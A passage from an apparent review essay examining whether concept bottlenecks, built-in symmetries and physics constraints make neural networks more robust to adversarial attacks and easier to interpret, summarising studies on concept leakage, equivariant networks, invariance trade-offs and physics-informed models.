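| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without a concept layer | 17.3% | – |

On the X-rays, the joint model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But giving the true concept values to a joint model trained with a very small λ made its predictions slightly worse, which shouldn't happen if each score measures the concept it is named after.

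Koh and colleagues also trained bird models on pictures with each species pasted onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. This is evidence that encoded concepts can make a model rely less on a misleading cue. However, the test didn't involve adversarial attacks, and 48.2% is still a high error rate. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have this effect.

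### Leakage

A concept such as "has a red shoulder patch" is either true or false, but a model's score for it can be any number from 0 to 1. The extra precision can carry information about something other than the concept, which is called leakage.

Suppose another model uses only the red patch, with the formula 20 × (red patch) − 5. It gives crows a patch score of 0.1 and female red-winged blackbirds, which are brown and streaky, a score of 0.4. Both scores are below 0.5, so a reader takes them to mean "no red patch". But the totals are −3 and +3, and the model identifies both species correctly. If a birdwatcher correctly changes the female's score to 0 because she has no patch, her total falls to −5 and the model wrongly answers "crow".

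Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily leakage arises. They trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, excluding every 4 and 5, to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were therefore false for every picture. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The true concept values contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

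The concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward it for encoding the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept score reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between having the concept and not having it. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second network can use such differences.

They also tried meaningless concepts, defined by dividing the space of possible pictures at random. These leaked too, and using more of them increased the leakage. This test works much like a scrambled-knowledge control and shows that a concept score can help predict a label even when the concept is unrelated to the label. A model's score for "increased tremors" could therefore predict Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease weren't strongly related in the data.

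Joint training makes the problem worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so they must have used information that the concept doesn't contain. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, hardly better than with one.

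Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heatmaps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. The heatmap methods may be at fault, as Margeloiu and colleagues admit, but the training labels could also explain the results. Koh and colleagues had assigned attributes to each species by majority vote, so if most pictured crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as having them. A network could therefore learn to predict wing colour from any feature that identifies the species.

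Leakage weakens the second and third premises. The score no longer measures only what it is named for, and the hidden information reaches the label through the named part, so removing every other connection doesn't stop it.

### Measuring leakage

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because a score like the female blackbird's 0.4 still counts as a correct "no". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

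Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage from the task occurs when

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

In the digit experiment, only the right-hand side was zero. Leakage between concepts occurs when two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than their true values do. Parisini and colleagues score both comparisons and report that the scores strongly predict how models behave when someone corrects their concepts. They trace leakage to four main causes: concept representations that can hold too much information, incomplete lists of concepts, an unsuitable label predictor, and too little weight on concept accuracy in training.

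These measurements are still difficult because mutual information has to be estimated from limited data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a similar measure but validated it mainly on synthetic data, where they controlled the amount of leakage.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a task-leakage score of 0.0523, while a model called ECBM scored 0.0017, apparently the best result. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores have low leakage because the model doesn't need them to predict the label, so they can't explain its answers. A leakage score therefore needs to be paired with an intervention test, which would show whether the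 label depends on the concepts.

### Repairs and their cost

One repair is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. The female blackbird and the crow would then both get 0, and the model could no longer distinguish them. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with rounded concepts and independent training has no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the pictures.

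Other repairs keep the continuous scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which removes correlations between concepts, and could still predict each concept from parts of the network assigned to other concepts. They also gave a model an extra unnamed unit to capture missing information, but the named units still leaked. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training each concept's representation to keep all the information about that concept and nothing more.

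All of these have the same difficulty. If the listed concepts don't determine the label, a model without leakage has to be less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3%.

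Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this kind of leakage can be benign. The hybrid's training added a penalty for predicting the wrong species when every named concept was set to its true value. With this penalty, correcting concepts improved the hybrid's accuracy. He also compared the five heaviest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the leak-free model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two leak-free models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. He concludes that if the leak-free model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

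The comparison shows that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way as the leak-free model. It does not show that those concepts explain the hybrid's answers, because the five heaviest weights leave out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed units. Many small contributions from those units can together decide which species the hybrid picks, just as 3,072 tiny changes could overturn a linear classifier's answer. The unnamed units must often affect the result, because the hybrid identifies far more birds than the leak-free model with the same named concepts.

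Another of his experiments shows why successful corrections aren't enough either. He applied the penalty to an ordinary network and treated 22 of its units as concepts, without training them to predict those concepts. Setting these units to the concepts' true values improved the network's answers. Without correction, they scored a bird with the concept above one without it about 81% of the time, compared with about 94% for the hybrid's trained concepts. The network had learned to respond to corrections, but its own concept scores were less reliable than the hybrid's.

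Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable only if its output can be traced completely to the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model can't offer a better one when important concepts are missing. He is probably right that practitioners should use the hybrid if they need an accurate model that accepts corrections. But the claim that built-in knowledge explains a model's predictions holds only if the model meets the stricter definition, and the hybrid doesn't.

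### Attacks on the explanation

Even if all three premises hold, an attacker can target the concepts. In the two-concept bird model, a clear photograph of a male blackbird scores 0.9 for the red patch and 0.1 for a large body, giving a total of 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3. If a tiny change to the picture raises the large-body score to 0.95, the total falls to 3.6 − 2.85 = 0.75. The answer is still "blackbird", but the explanation now describes a large bird.

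Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied attacks of this kind, which change the predicted concepts but not the label. A standard robustness test checks only the label, so it would count these attacks as failed. But a false report of a bone spur could mislead a radiologist who relies on the model's reasons, even when the overall grade is correct. The explanation in this case is wrong about the image but still faithful, because the model did use the wrong score.

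Sinha and colleagues propose a defence based on adversarial training. Building concepts into a model doesn't by itself protect them from attack. Parisini and colleagues also cite recent work in which leakage made backdoor attacks easier. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model so that a hidden trigger controls its predictions.

### Robust models have more readable gradients

Better evidence supports a link in the other direction, from robustness to more readable explanations. The gradient that an attacker uses to find harmful changes can also be drawn as a heatmap, with one slope for each pixel value. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that these heatmaps look like noise for ordinary networks but tend to follow the edges and shapes of the object for adversarially trained ones.

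A linear classifier shows why the two might go together, because its gradient is just its list of weights. If there is no constant term, the smallest change that brings a picture x to the boundary between two answers has the straight-line length

|w · x| / ‖w‖

where w is the list of weights, w · x is the score and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The same formula measures how closely the weights match the picture. For a picture with just two pixels, of brightness 0.8 and 0.6, the weights 4 and 3 are in the same proportions as the picture, and the distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. With weights of 4 and −3, which don't resemble the picture, the distance is only 1.4/5 = 0.28.

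Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proved this relation for linear models in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. The relation they found in neural networks was similar but weaker, because a network's slopes change from one input to another.

The gradient is equally faithful for both kinds of network, because in each case it correctly gives the slope at that picture. The ordinary network's gradient looks like noise because its output responds to patterns that people can't recognise, such as the ones in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training makes the gradient more readable by changing the network so that more of what it responds to is visible to people.

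The link also doesn't support the usual argument for knowledge encoding. The networks became more readable when their designers trained them against attacks, without giving them named concepts or rules. This doesn't show that making a model more readable will make it harder to attack. A designer could add a penalty that pushes gradients to look like the object in each training picture. The network might satisfy the penalty on those pictures but still be fooled by small changes to them, which only an attack on the finished model would reveal.

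## Geometry: networks that respect symmetry

A task has a symmetry if some change to the input has a known effect on the right answer. For example, rotating an aerial photograph by 90 degrees doesn't change which aeroplanes it shows, but rotates their outlines by the same angle. Designers can build a symmetry into an architecture so that training cannot remove it, whereas training can overwrite the rules in a network like Towell and Shavlik's. Symmetry is therefore a good test of whether hard-wired knowledge protects a network against attack.

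### Equivariance and invariance

A model f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way:

f(T x) = T′ f(x) for every input x and every transformation T in a chosen set

For a model that draws the outlines of aeroplanes, T and T′ can both mean "turn by 90 degrees". A model that only names the type of aeroplane should give the same answer whichever way up the photograph is. This special case, in which T′ leaves the output alone, is invariance:

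f(T x) = f(x)

The chosen set of transformations has to be a group, meaning that applying any two in a row gives another in the set, and that the set contains the reverse of each. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Shifts of the image form another, and the layers of an ordinary convolutional network are already equivariant to those, apart from effects at the image's edges.

### One filter in four rotations

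An ordinary convolution filter can give a different output when the image is rotated. For example, a two-by-two filter might have 2 and 1 in its top row and zeros below. The network multiplies each filter value by the brightness beneath it and adds the results. On a patch with 3 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, this gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating the patch 90 degrees clockwise makes its top row 0 and 3, so the filter gives 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. A copy of the filter rotated the same way gives 7 again, because each filter value is multiplied by the same brightness as before.

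Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, used this fact to design the group convolution. The layer makes four copies of each filter, one for each quarter turn, and slides all four across the picture, producing four response maps. The copies share their weights, so the network only has to learn one filter for each set of four.

When the picture turns clockwise by 90 degrees, each copy's map turns with it and moves to the next place in the cycle, with the fourth map moving to the first place. The responses keep the same strength. Filters in later layers look at all four maps together, and each layer copies its filters by turning them and shifting them round the same cycle. Such a filter and its copies can detect two edges of a road sign that meet at a certain angle, whichever quarter turn the sign has made. At the end, the network takes the largest response over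 the four orientations, which makes its answer invariant to these turns.

Taking the largest response before the end of the network throws away information about how the parts lie relative to each other. Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of them, a network that took the largest response after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that did so only at the end misclassified 2.28%, with about as many weights as the ordinary network.

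Cohen and Welling also reduced the error of a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 9.45% to 6.46% by using layers that handle quarter turns and mirror images. Objects in CIFAR-10 usually stand upright, so quarter turns aren't really a symmetry of that data, as they acknowledge. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the built-in knowledge is true of the task. The layers also produce more feature maps from the same number of weights, which may help regardless of the geometry.

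Guaranteeing exact equivariance leaves little choice of architecture. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews a proof by Kondor and Trivedi that a neural network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure. In practice, the guarantee has gaps. Many networks save computation by keeping only every second position in a feature map, and such a layer is equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels. A guarantee for quarter turns does not cover a 30-degree rotation, which also requires software to estimate brightness values between pixels.

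### What the guarantee covers

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Its copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees are three other points, usually far away. A network that is invariant to these rotations must give the same answer at all four points, but a tiny change to any of the four images may still change its answer.

An attacker who can change each brightness value by at most 8/255 stays close to one of these points. The quarter-turned copies are isolated from each other, so invariance to quarter turns covers none of the 3,072 directions in which a picture can change. Invariance to turns by any angle would cover one direction at each picture, because a very slight turn is a small change. Adding horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and changes of size would bring the total to four, and symmetry would place no direct restriction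 on the other 3,068.

Invariance even helps the attacker. If a change δ fools the network on a picture x, then the rotated change fools it on the rotated picture, because f(T(x + δ)) = f(x + δ). One successful attack on an upright photograph therefore gives the attacker three more, one for each rotated copy.

Symmetry is more obviously relevant when an attacker can only rotate or shift the image. Even then, a change to the loss worked better than networks with hand-designed equivariance. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) adds a term that encourages the model to keep its answer under the worst rotation or shift. This reduced errors on such images by 20% in relative terms on CIFAR-10, without extra computation. Gaps in the architectural guarantee may partly explain why the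 equivariant networks did worse.

### The case for a gain in robustness

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, argue that symmetry also protects against small changes in brightness. Their first theorem says that in an equivariant network the slopes that attackers follow have the same overall size at every turned copy of a picture. This matters because a picture's distance from the nearest wrong answer is at least

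(lead of the correct class over its rival) / (steepest slope of that lead nearby)

If the lead is 2 and the steepest slope is 10, the distance is at least 0.2. The theorem extends this bound to all four copies.

Wang and colleagues conclude that equivariant networks have better robustness bounds, but the theorem shows only that the slopes are equal and doesn't limit how steep they are. If the steepest slope were 1,000, all four copies would have the same useless bound of 0.002. Their second theorem splits a small change into a part that runs along the set of transformed copies and a part at right angles to it. In the proof, they state that symmetry does not constrain how the slopes vary in the second part. For quarter turns, every small change belongs to the second part.

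Their experimental results are more impressive than the theory. A ten-layer network with rotation-equivariant convolutions throughout, trained without adversarial examples, classified 64.96% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under PGD at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.03, just under the usual limit of 8/255, it still managed 52.37%. RobustBench's undefended reference network scores 0% at 8/255, although under the stronger AutoAttack. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare their network with an ordinary one that had adversarial training:

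| Limit ε | Equivariant network under PGD | Adversarially trained network under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.02 | 58.87% | 60.4% |
| 0.03 | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.80% | 42.1% |

Under PGD, adversarial training is more accurate than the equivariant network at all four perturbation limits. Under FGSM, a weaker, single-step attack, the equivariant network is ahead at ε = 0.03 (67.09% against 66.1%) and ε = 0.05 (60.23% against 57.3%). Because this advantage disappears under PGD, the natural next step would be to test a stronger attack, but Wang and colleagues report only these two. They don't include AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack or an adaptive attack, so the network's true robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 could be much lower than 64.96%.

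Even if the gains are real, other results in the paper make it doubtful that symmetry causes them. Most of the networks have equivariant layers only near the input, in branches parallel to an ordinary convolution. The best of these concatenates the outputs of a rotation branch, a scale branch and the ordinary convolution. Another network has the same three branches but sums their outputs with learned weights, and the accuracy of its ten-layer version under PGD fell to almost nothing at the larger perturbation limits. Both networks contain the same geometric knowledge, so how they combine the branches must matter a great deal.

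The scale branch is also effective, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues point out that the first theorem doesn't apply to scaling. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 2.49% for the ordinary network, 24.72% with a rotation branch, 21.34% with a scale branch and 29.62% with both. They suggest that combining several sizes of the picture smooths the network's slopes. That is plausible, but a branch that only blurred the picture might have the same effect without any knowledge of scale.

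A scrambled-knowledge control could help settle this. The control network would have the same branches and the same number of filter copies, but a fixed random shuffle of each filter's values would replace the rotation. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

They also attacked pictures from CIFAR-10C, a version of the dataset with 19 kinds of corruption such as fog, noise and compression. The average accuracies were:

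| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 0.38% |
| With rotation branch | 13.59% | 0.81% |
| With rotation and scale branches | 2.95% | 0.00% |

At ε = 0.03, the rotation branch more than doubles the accuracy, but only to 0.81%. The network with both branches was the most robust of the five designs on uncorrupted pictures, but on corrupted pictures it does worse than the ordinary network. Even after JPEG compression, which often has little visible effect, it scores 4.35% at ε = 0.01, against the ordinary network's 8.68%. A defence that fails on compressed photographs has little practical use. One possible explanation for the failure is that gradient masking made the attacks on uncorrupted pictures miss harmful changes.

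### Why ignoring position can be costly

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that invariance can make attacks easier. Its simplest example has two pictures, one for each class. Suppose each has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, all grey (0) except the middle one, which is white (+1) in the first picture and black (−1) in the second.

The best linear classifier gives the middle pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. The pictures score +1 and −1, and the boundary between the classes lies at 0. An attacker has to change the middle pixel by 1, which erases the dot, so each picture is at a distance of 1 from the boundary.

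Now suppose the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears. A white dot at pixel i has a score of wᵢ, the weight of that pixel, so every weight must be positive. The dot's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, or wᵢ / ‖w‖. The smallest of these distances is largest when all the weights are equal. The length of a vector of 1,024 equal weights is √1,024 = 32 times a single weight, so the distance is 1/32.

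This classifier adds up the brightness of the whole picture. An attacker can subtract 1/1,024 from every pixel, which lowers the white-dot picture's total from 1 to 0. If 256 levels cover the range from black to white, each pixel changes by about an eighth of one level, and the dot looks as white as before. Larger pictures are more vulnerable, because the distance is 1/√d for a picture with d pixels, or 1/224 at 224 × 224 pixels.

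The example also shows why gentler slopes aren't enough. Averaging the one-pixel classifier over all 1,024 positions reduces the length of its weights from 1 to 1/32, which makes its slopes gentler. But it also reduces the white dot's score from 1 to 1/1,024, so the dot's distance from the boundary shrinks to 1/32.

Most of this loss comes from combining invariance with a linear score. Another classifier that ignores position could add the brightest value in the picture to the darkest. The white-dot picture would score 1 + 0 = 1, and the smallest successful attack would lower both the dot and one grey pixel by 0.5, a change of length about 0.71 whatever the size of the picture. No classifier that ignores position can guarantee a larger distance for both classes, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2, or about 1.41, apart. Ignoring position therefore only has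 to reduce the length of the smallest successful attack from 1 to 0.71.

Training doesn't seem to find the better solution. Singla and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide convolutional network learns the total-brightness boundary. They also trained real convolutional networks on the two pictures and found that an attacker needed a change of only about 1/√d to fool them, compared with close to 1 for fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every position.

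### Trade-offs in trained networks

In their most controlled test on real data, Singla and colleagues trained a series of networks on handwritten digits. The networks had the same number and size of filters and differed only in their padding, a border that repeats pixels from the opposite edge of the picture. After a random shift, the network with no padding gave the same answer about 18% of the time, compared with about 98% for the network with the most padding. The networks that were more consistent under shifts were less robust to a ten-step PGD attack.

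The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On ImageNet, AlexNet's predictions were consistent under shifts 78% of the time, compared with more than 85% for newer convolutional networks, and AlexNet lost accuracy more slowly under attack. But it also differs from those networks in many other ways. All these comparisons, including the one on digits, used undefended networks, so they measure how quickly the networks fail, not whether any of them is safe.

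The effect of invariance depends on the data, and in one of Singla and colleagues' artificial datasets it was reversed. The classes in that dataset consisted of regular waves, and fooling a convolutional network took an average change of 0.272, compared with 0.129 for a fully connected one. When the classes consisted of random signals, the figures were 0.033 and 0.113. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of waves of the same frequency, which already belong to its class, so a network that ignores position has little more to separate. The shifted copies of a random signal spread out in every direction and come close to the other class.

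*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) found a similar conflict for rotations. Training on rotated images made both ordinary and group-equivariant networks more consistent under rotation, but easier to attack. Even a network with built-in equivariance to quarter turns can therefore lose robustness as it learns to ignore other angles. Because the additional invariance came from the training data, the experiment doesn't show that group convolutions themselves reduce robustness.

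Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial dataset. The attack in their proof changes each input value by at most 4/√d, where d is the number of values in the input, so larger inputs can be attacked with smaller changes to each value. To ease this conflict, they propose a training schedule that gradually makes both the rotations and the attacks harder.

### When the model ignores too much

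In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues study images altered so that the right answer changes but the model's answer doesn't, which is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. They find a trade-off between resisting these attacks and resisting ordinary ones, and their experiments include handwritten digits. If the attack limit is large enough for a few added strokes to turn a 3 into an 8, a model that still answers "3" passes the standard robustness test even though it is wrong.

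A built-in symmetry can cause the same kind of error. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) point out in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that ignoring rotation may be sensible for cell nuclei under a microscope but not for handwritten digits, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. A rotation-invariant network must give both images the same output.

Cohen and Welling's result on rotated digits suggests that a rotated 6 isn't quite the same shape as a 9. If the two were indistinguishable, any model would get about half the 6s and 9s wrong, or roughly 10% of all digits, but their network got only 2.28% wrong. It must have separated many of them by small differences in handwriting. A network that relies on such small details may be vulnerable to attack, because an attacker can easily change them.

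### Guarantees for symmetric tasks

Schuchardt and colleagues respond to these trade-offs by questioning the usual definition of robustness. Their argument is clearest for data whose symmetry is exact. A 3D scanner describes an object as a list of points, and the order of the list doesn't matter. Suppose an object has two points, at positions 0 and 1. Swapping them in the list changes each entry by 1 and moves the whole list by √2, although the object hasn't changed. A standard test with a small ε would never include this swap, even if the swap changed the model's answer.

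When a molecule rotates, the forces a model predicts on its atoms should rotate with it. A test that rewards unchanged outputs would therefore penalise correct behaviour.

Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let the attacker make a small change and then apply any transformation in the group, however large. The tester reverses the transformation in the output before comparing it with the original prediction. In slightly simplified notation, a prediction f(x) is robust if

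distance between f(x) and T′⁻¹ f(T x′) ≤ τ

for every x′ within ε of x and every T in the group, where T′⁻¹ reverses the effect of T on the output and τ is the tolerated error. For a classifier, τ is 0.

If the model has the same symmetries as the task, f(T x′) equals T′ f(x′), so reversing T′ leaves f(x′) and the new condition becomes ordinary robustness. Any guarantee for small changes then extends to all rotated or reordered versions of the input, without a search through them. Even computing the distance between two graphs, such as citation networks, under the best matching of their nodes can be impractically slow.

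The proof also shows that symmetry does little for ordinary robustness, which must come from another source. Schuchardt and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and work out when smoothing preserves the model's symmetry. Smoothing with noise that is equally strong in all directions preserves rotational symmetry, because rotating the noise doesn't change its statistics.

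They tested this on 3D objects in 40 classes, using two networks, PointNet and DGCNN. With smoothing, both classified more than 80% of the objects correctly, but DGCNN was provably robust on considerably more of them. Both networks ignore the order of the points, so this symmetry can't explain the difference.

Schuchardt and colleagues predicted forces for eight kinds of molecule and guaranteed a limit on how much small changes in the atoms' positions could alter the predictions. On average, this limit was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's ordinary error. The changes in position were at most 2 femtometres, though, and a typical chemical bond is around 100,000 femtometres long. They describe the guarantee as protection mainly against measurement and simulation errors, not against an attacker.

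The case for building in symmetry is strong for molecules, 3D scans and citation networks, because a model without it might fail when its input is merely reordered. The case is less clear for photographs, since few of their symmetries are exact. Schuchardt and colleagues warn that attackers could use a model's known symmetries to narrow their search.

### Explanations that turn with the input

Wang and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of equivariant networks. But a group convolution doesn't give its filters meanings that people know, as the first premise of the argument for explainability requires. Each map has a known orientation, so a person can tell that one filter copy is a quarter turn from another, but what the filter detects is as unclear as in an ordinary network.

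Symmetry does offer a way to test explanations. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023). If a model is invariant to quarter turns, a heatmap E should turn with the picture:

E(T x) = T E(x)

Suppose the heatmap for an upright stop sign highlights the lettering. When the image is rotated a quarter turn, the heatmap should highlight the same letters in their new position. If it highlights the sky instead, at least one of the two heatmaps is misleading, because the model treats both images alike. An explanation in words, such as a list of the concepts the model used, should stay the same when the image is rotated.

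The test is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right heatmap for either picture, only how the two should be related. It works only if the model has the symmetry. An ordinary network might use different features for the turned sign, and a faithful heatmap would then have to show that difference.

However, the test is easy to pass. For an exactly invariant network, the plain gradient always turns with the picture, even when it looks like noise to a person. A method that only highlighted edges would also pass. The test can expose an inconsistent explanation, but passing it doesn't mean the explanation shows why the model answered "stop sign".

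## Physics: equations and conservation laws as constraints

Physical equations are more specific than symmetries, which relate the answers to two inputs but don't determine either answer. If a pharmacologist knows how quickly the body removes a drug, they can calculate its concentration at every later time from one measurement. Researchers put such equations into the loss or the architecture, or use them to simulate training data.

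### An equation in the loss

Physics-informed neural networks became widely known through a 2019 paper by Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis. Suppose a drug's concentration x falls at a rate proportional to the amount left:

dx/dt = −kx

The network takes a time t and outputs an estimated concentration x̂(t). Its loss is

average of (x̂(tᵢ) − xᵢ)² + λ · average of (dx̂/dt + k·x̂)² at times sⱼ

The first average covers the measured concentrations xᵢ. The second covers any times sⱼ the designer chooses, including times with no measurements. Software computes the slope dx̂/dt directly from the network. If k is 0.5 per hour and the network outputs 2 with a slope of −0.8, the penalty at that time is (−0.8 + 0.5 × 2)² = 0.04, and it would be zero if the slope were −1.

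The equation helps most when measurements are scarce. *VERaiPHY* (2026) notes that these networks can in principle extrapolate beyond their training data, but that researchers should always validate such predictions.

The two parts of the loss can be hard to balance. A network that always outputs zero satisfies the decay equation, and only the measurements rule this out. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing Possible Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that training can fail on simple problems, such as a wave that moves at a constant speed. The networks learned slow waves but not fast ones, although they were large enough to represent both. Starting with a slow wave and gradually speeding it up, or solving one short stretch of time after another, reduced the errors by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

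*The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (2026) lists other remedies, including methods that adjust the training when one part of the loss dominates. Physics-informed networks have since helped with much harder problems. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (McShannon and Dietrich, 2026) cites a 2025 study that used them to investigate singularities in fluid equations, where a solution breaks down.

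### A network that conserves energy

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski built a conservation law into the architecture in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). For a weight on a spring, an ordinary network might directly predict how the position q and momentum p change. A Hamiltonian network instead outputs a single number H, which stands for the energy, and computes the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

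Here ∂H/∂p is the slope of H when only p changes. Along the predicted motion, H stays constant because its two sources of change cancel:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This holds for any weights, so training can't remove it, although calculating the motion in finite time steps introduces small errors. However, the network conserves the H it has learned, which may differ from the real energy. The basic architecture also can't represent a pendulum that loses energy to friction.

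Conserving energy doesn't protect a prediction from a false starting point. Suppose the spring's energy is (q² + p²)/2 and the sensors correctly report q = 3 and p = 4, which gives 12.5. If an attacker changes the reading of q to 3.5, the calculated energy becomes 14.125. A perfectly trained Hamiltonian network would then conserve the wrong energy for the rest of the prediction.

### Learning from simulations

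Neural operators learn the map from a problem's inputs to its whole solution. For example, the input could be the starting temperature along a metal bar, and the solution would be the temperature along the bar at every later time. Once trained on many solved examples, a neural operator can produce an answer in milliseconds, where a detailed simulation may take hours. In DeepONet, a common design, one network converts the input into coefficients b₁, b₂, …, and another converts a location into values t₁, t₂, …. The prediction at that location is b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + …, usually plus a constant.

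A neural operator trained only on simulations does not meet von Rueden and colleagues' definition of informed machine learning, but a physics-informed version does because its loss also includes the governing equation.

Claims that learned models outperform standard numerical solvers call for caution. *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found that, of 76 papers claiming to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. For example, a speed comparison is weak if the solver computes a far more accurate answer than the network, when a coarser and faster calculation would have been accurate enough.

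*Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems* (Jekic, Natsaridou et al., 2025) compared these networks with a conventional baseline for estimating a fluid's viscosity from noisy measurements. In one two-dimensional test, the baseline had a prediction error of 0.0013, compared with 0.01 for the best physics-informed network. But the networks scaled better as the problems became computationally harder.

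### What a law does to an attacker

Suppose 5 litres of water per second flow into a junction, and two pipes carry away 3 and 2. An attacker can falsify the two outflow meters but not the inflow meter. If the outflow meters read 4 and 2, checking that total outflow equals inflow exposes the change, because 6 litres can't leave when only 5 arrive. If they read 4 and 1, the check passes although both readings are wrong.

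Without the check, the attacker could change the two readings independently. With it, anything added to one reading has to come off the other, so one direction of attack remains. In general, a list of changes δ passes a set of linear balance equations with coefficients Φ if

Φδ = 0

An attacker who controls n readings constrained by m independent equations can still change them in n − m independent directions without violating the equations. With 100 readings and 20 equations, that leaves 80 directions.

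A second independent equation would remove the last direction in which an attacker can change the junction's readings undetected. For example, the first pipe might fill a tank whose trusted gauge shows the volume rising by 3 litres per second. If the attacker can also falsify the gauge, there are three readings and two equations, which again leaves one direction. Real meters are also noisy, so any practical check has to tolerate small imbalances.

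*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studied constraints of this kind in simulations of a power grid and a water-treatment system. It assumed an attacker who could falsify only some of the sensors and had no access to the operator's model. Falsified readings that respected the physical constraints still significantly reduced the performance of learned attack detectors. The constraints rule out many crude attacks, but a learned model still needs protection against attacks that satisfy them.

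### When the right answer changes too

In physics, changing the input usually changes the correct answer, so an unchanged output can be a mistake, whereas a tiny change to a photograph of a stop sign doesn't alter the correct label.

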